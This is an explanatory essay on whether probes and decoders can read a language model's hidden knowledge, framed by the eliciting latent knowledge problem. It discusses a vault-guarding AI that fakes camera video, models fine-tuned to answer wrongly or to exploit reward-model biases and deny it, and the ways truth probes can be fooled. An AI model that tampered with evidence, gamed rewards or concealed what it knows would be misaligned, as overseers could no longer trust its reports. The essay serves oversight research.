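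If a model uses a map, moving a city 15 degrees east on that map should shift the model's answer about the city's solar time by an hour and change its answers about the city's distance and direction from every other city by amounts that geometry fixes. All these answers should be consistent with one new position. If the model uses associations instead, its answers might move in roughly the right direction but be inconsistent with one another.

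Positions far from any city would best distinguish a model that uses a map from one that relies on associations. The midpoint between Lisbon and New York is in the ocean, roughly 2,800 kilometers from each. If a researcher moves a city's hidden state to that point, a model that uses a map should give about that distance to both cities, whereas one that relies on associations would more likely give a mixture of Portuguese and American answers. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the altered hidden state might be unlike any that the model normally produces. The teleported taxi comes closest to passing such a test, since its next move and its next position both fit the new intersection. For real cities, Chen and colleagues asked only for the country, which a model could also infer from word statistics.

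## What the findings mean for eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to care about what a probe can read. If a model encodes information its overseers can't check, they may have to read it from the hidden states, because the model's answer could be wrong or misleading. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem and explains why the obvious solution might fail.

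### A vault with a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone, even though the video looks perfect.

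The developers therefore add a component, called the reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A probe is a very simple reporter. They train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope it also answers truthfully in cases people can't. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly: a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, and a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

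| What happened | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the video | No | No | Yes |

Human mistakes make the problem worse. If people label 10,000 cases and get 100 wrong, the human simulator matches every label while the direct translator disagrees with the 100 wrong ones, so training favors the simulator.

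Better labels don't solve the problem either. Someone who secretly planned the tampering could correctly label cases that other people would misjudge. But a reporter could then simulate a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever two situations produce the same video, while a direct translator's answers can differ. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* suggests using this difference. Developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more, but a reporter could earn that reward by adding randomness. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says its researchers could describe a failure for every training strategy they had thought of, though such failures might not come up in practice.

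### Why entity probes look encouraging

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would learn to translate, because the system already understands the situation. The county probes seem to support this, since they work in states left out of their training and often need only 25 labels. Each probe is a weighted sum, which looks like a simple translation and is far too simple to simulate a person's reasoning.

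However, a language model learns from what people write, so its hidden states may contain what people believe about a county in a form that a probe can read as easily as the truth. The county results can't show which of the two a probe would pick up, because the labels were official statistics. If the labels had been people's guesses, the probe might have learned the counties' reputations.

### Three explanations for the gap

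A probe can be more accurate than the model's own answer for several reasons. The model may have an estimate that it doesn't report (a withheld estimate). The hidden state may instead contain only clues that the model never combined, such as a county's income and region, which the probe learns to combine from its labels (an assembled estimate). Or the model may report its estimate badly because of the answer's format, rounding or caution (a garbled estimate).

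| | Training with few labels | Transfer without labels | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld estimate | Should work | Should work if the model stores all its estimates in one format | May not help, if the model can't put the estimate into words |
| Assembled estimate | Should work only if a few broad clues are enough | Should fail | Should help if the model can write down the clues and weigh them |
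| Garbled estimate | Should work | Should work with the model's own answers as labels | Should close much of the gap |

An estimate resembles the missing diamond in the eliciting latent knowledge problem only if the model has computed it and withholds it. If a probe assembles the estimate from other information in the model, the model never computed it, so a reporter has nothing to translate into an answer. If the model computes the estimate but garbles it in its answer, a better question may be enough to elicit it.

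Caution alone can't explain the county results. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that training models not to make things up may have made them less likely to guess. But Llama gave a number almost every time it had to complete a sentence, for all nine county statistics and all nine company statistics.

Rounding is a better candidate, since Llama's answers bunched on a few values. If the model rounds an internal estimate to two values and gives one of them for a share $p$ of the counties, the estimate's rank correlation with the truth is multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, as with party labels. For overdue mortgages, rounding could conceivably explain the drop from the probe's 0.70 to the written answers' 0.41, since it would require about 87% of counties to get the same answer. For businesses per 100,000 people, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.03, which would require Llama to give the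 same answer for all but about two of the 3,142 counties, but it typically gave several different values within a single state. Rounding also can't explain the result for burglaries in EU regions, where the order was reversed.

Reasoning helped most on the three county statistics where the ordinary model did worst, so part of the gap between the probe and the model's answers on those statistics came from how the model answered. But the probe still did better than the reasoning model on most statistics.

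The results with few labels are harder to interpret, because 25 labels could be enough either to find an estimate the model had made but not stated, or to learn how a few broad clues combine. The company results favor the second explanation, because naming the statistic in the prompt usually made no difference, and the model is unlikely to have worked out a company's cost-to-revenue ratio before the prompt mentioned it.

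Transfer from other statistics failed, as expected if the estimates are assembled, though a model could also withhold each estimate in a different format. Training on the model's own answers worked, as expected if the model garbles its estimates, but the network also had the true figures for the same counties' other statistics. On balance, assembled estimates seem the most likely explanation for the rarest statistics, with some garbling on others. The model may also withhold estimates, but this isn't needed to explain any of the county results.

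### Models trained to give wrong answers

A more direct approach is to train a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, a model asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere answers yes in Bob's case if the city is in the Eastern Hemisphere.

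The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. As on Garg's scale, they calculated how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe recovered. The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers for Alice. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its average AUROC in that test was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. On the hemisphere questions it recovered 92%.

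Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to write. The truth and the model's output coincide on Alice's prompts, so training can't separate them, just as it can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as the best one on the type of question used in training. This rule doesn't require knowing the right answers for Bob.

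These results are good evidence that a model can encode the truth in a form a probe can read, even while writing something else. But the fine-tuning taught the models both correct and wrong answers, with a name to mark which applied. A model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training might not encode the truth as clearly. The questions were also ones that well-informed people would answer correctly, so a probe that read what such people believe would have scored as well as one that read the truth.

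### Correct answers that a model never writes

The models in *Inside-Out* had no special training to answer wrongly. Its researchers asked three open models about 1,700 questions each on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to every question. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score. One question for Gemma 2 9B was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. (B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.)

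| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks the correct one higher in three pairs, asking the model about each answer does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. But the probe gives both correct answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so a rule that preferred such answers would have done as well as the probe.

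The overall results are more convincing. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The probe's labels can't have supplied these facts, because they recorded whether answers to other questions were right. This is a major advantage over the county probes, which were trained on the same statistic they had to estimate.

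Some of this knowledge could be elicited with a better question. Asking Llama whether a given answer was true worked far better than relying on the probability that it would write that answer. The gap between the probe and the best method based on outputs was only 14% for Llama, compared with 57% for Gemma. In practice, choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21% to 24% on average.

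A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out* because it compares answers to the same question. A signal that the model is recalling something about Volvo would not by itself rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

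### Truth probes without labels

If people's labels contain mistakes, a probe can learn the mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, which uses almost no labels. It takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$), and looks for a linear probe $p$ that minimizes

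$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, objected that truth is not the only property that meets these conditions. For example, a probe could detect whether a question contains the word "banana", giving 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the word is present, and the reverse if it is absent. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe does not track truth. In their experiments, the method tended to find whichever property was most prominent in the hidden states, such as a character's opinion mentioned in the prompt.

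Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes often failed on negated versions of the statements they had trained on. They also pointed out that a probe could satisfy the consistency conditions by tracking what is commonly believed instead of what is true. Such a probe would be a human simulator, even though no person had labelled its training data.

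The results from the quirky models support some of these doubts. Mallen and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they fitted it on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the questions, as its inventors had intended. Varying the wording of the prompts for Mistral 7B lowered the score of contrast-consistent search from 67% to about zero, while the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Contrast-consistent search also needs some labels to determine which end of its scale means "true". However, its probes seldom switched to following Bob's answers, which suggests that consistency may be more useful as an addition to labels than as a replacement.

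### Decoders that answer in words

An ordinary probe detects only what its builders trained it to detect. Newer methods, such as LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026), train decoders to answer questions about a model's hidden states in words. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a model extra weights that researchers can switch on to make it review its own answers.

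They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented biases in how a reward model scores answers, and to deny doing so. One such bias was a preference for answers that give countries' populations in parentheses. The model never admitted to exploiting a bias without the extra weights, but with them it caught 96.6% of the answers that exploited one and cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama that read the same answers caught 46.1% and cleared 98.3%. The reviews often named the invented bias, which the reviewer's training data never mentioned, so this knowledge must have come from the model itself.

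In the most accurate version, however, the extra weights were also active while the model reread its answer, which changed the hidden states. When Dietz and colleagues left the original hidden states unchanged, average accuracy on the two kinds of answer fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%, compared with 72% for the ordinary Llama. Some of the remaining advantage may come from training to review answers, which the ordinary Llama did not have.

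A separate decoder raises another difficulty because it is usually a language model with its own knowledge. Given the hidden state for Orange County, it could identify the county and then produce the unemployment rate from its own training. A correct rate would then show that the hidden state identifies the county, but not that it contains the rate.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, compared reading a model's hidden states with reading its text. They trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in the training data, so each model had to infer its word from example hints. The researchers converted hidden states at layer 32 directly into probabilities for words. The secret word ranked first in at least one of ten attempts for 35% of the models, and in the top five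 for 75%. Another language model that saw only the hints named the word for 95%. The researchers expect guessing from text to work less well when a model is concealing an objective, but their experiment doesn't show that reading hidden states would work better in that case.

### Checking answers that nobody knows

In all of these experiments, the researchers already had the right answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't use questions that defeat human experts, because they would have had no way to measure progress. But those are the questions people would need a reporter for. A direct translator and a human simulator would both be highly accurate on questions that people can check, so checking more questions of that kind can't distinguish them.

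Memorized facts make the evidence look stronger than it is. A recalled figure can be latent knowledge, as when GPT-4o had memorized growth figures that it declined to give. Extracting such a figure would be useful to someone who had no other source. But an author or a statistical office had already written it down, and the model learned it in that form. The facts about spouses and authors in *Inside-Out* came from Wikidata, a public database, so the models may well have been trained on them too. Success with memorized facts doesn't show that elicitation works for facts no one has written down.

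Unwritten facts could be harder to elicit because a model that worked out a fact for itself might represent it in a form that no simple probe can match to a question. A model that learned the fact from a sentence has at least encountered it in human terms. Christiano and colleagues worry that a system could predict the world accurately without using anything that corresponds to human concepts such as "diamond" or "robber". The secret words are a partial exception because, although no training document stated them, they were common English nouns that the model already knew.

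Researchers can test a probe on answers that become available later, such as official figures published after a model's training cutoff. They can't do this for tampering that nobody ever discovers.

A probe can be useful even if it is less accurate than its overseers, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the overseers are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a probe on 20%, independently of each other. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, and those disagreements will include 80% of the overseers' mistakes, so the overseers will know which questions to recheck. If the probe has instead learned to reproduce what the overseers believe, it will agree with them even when they are wrong.
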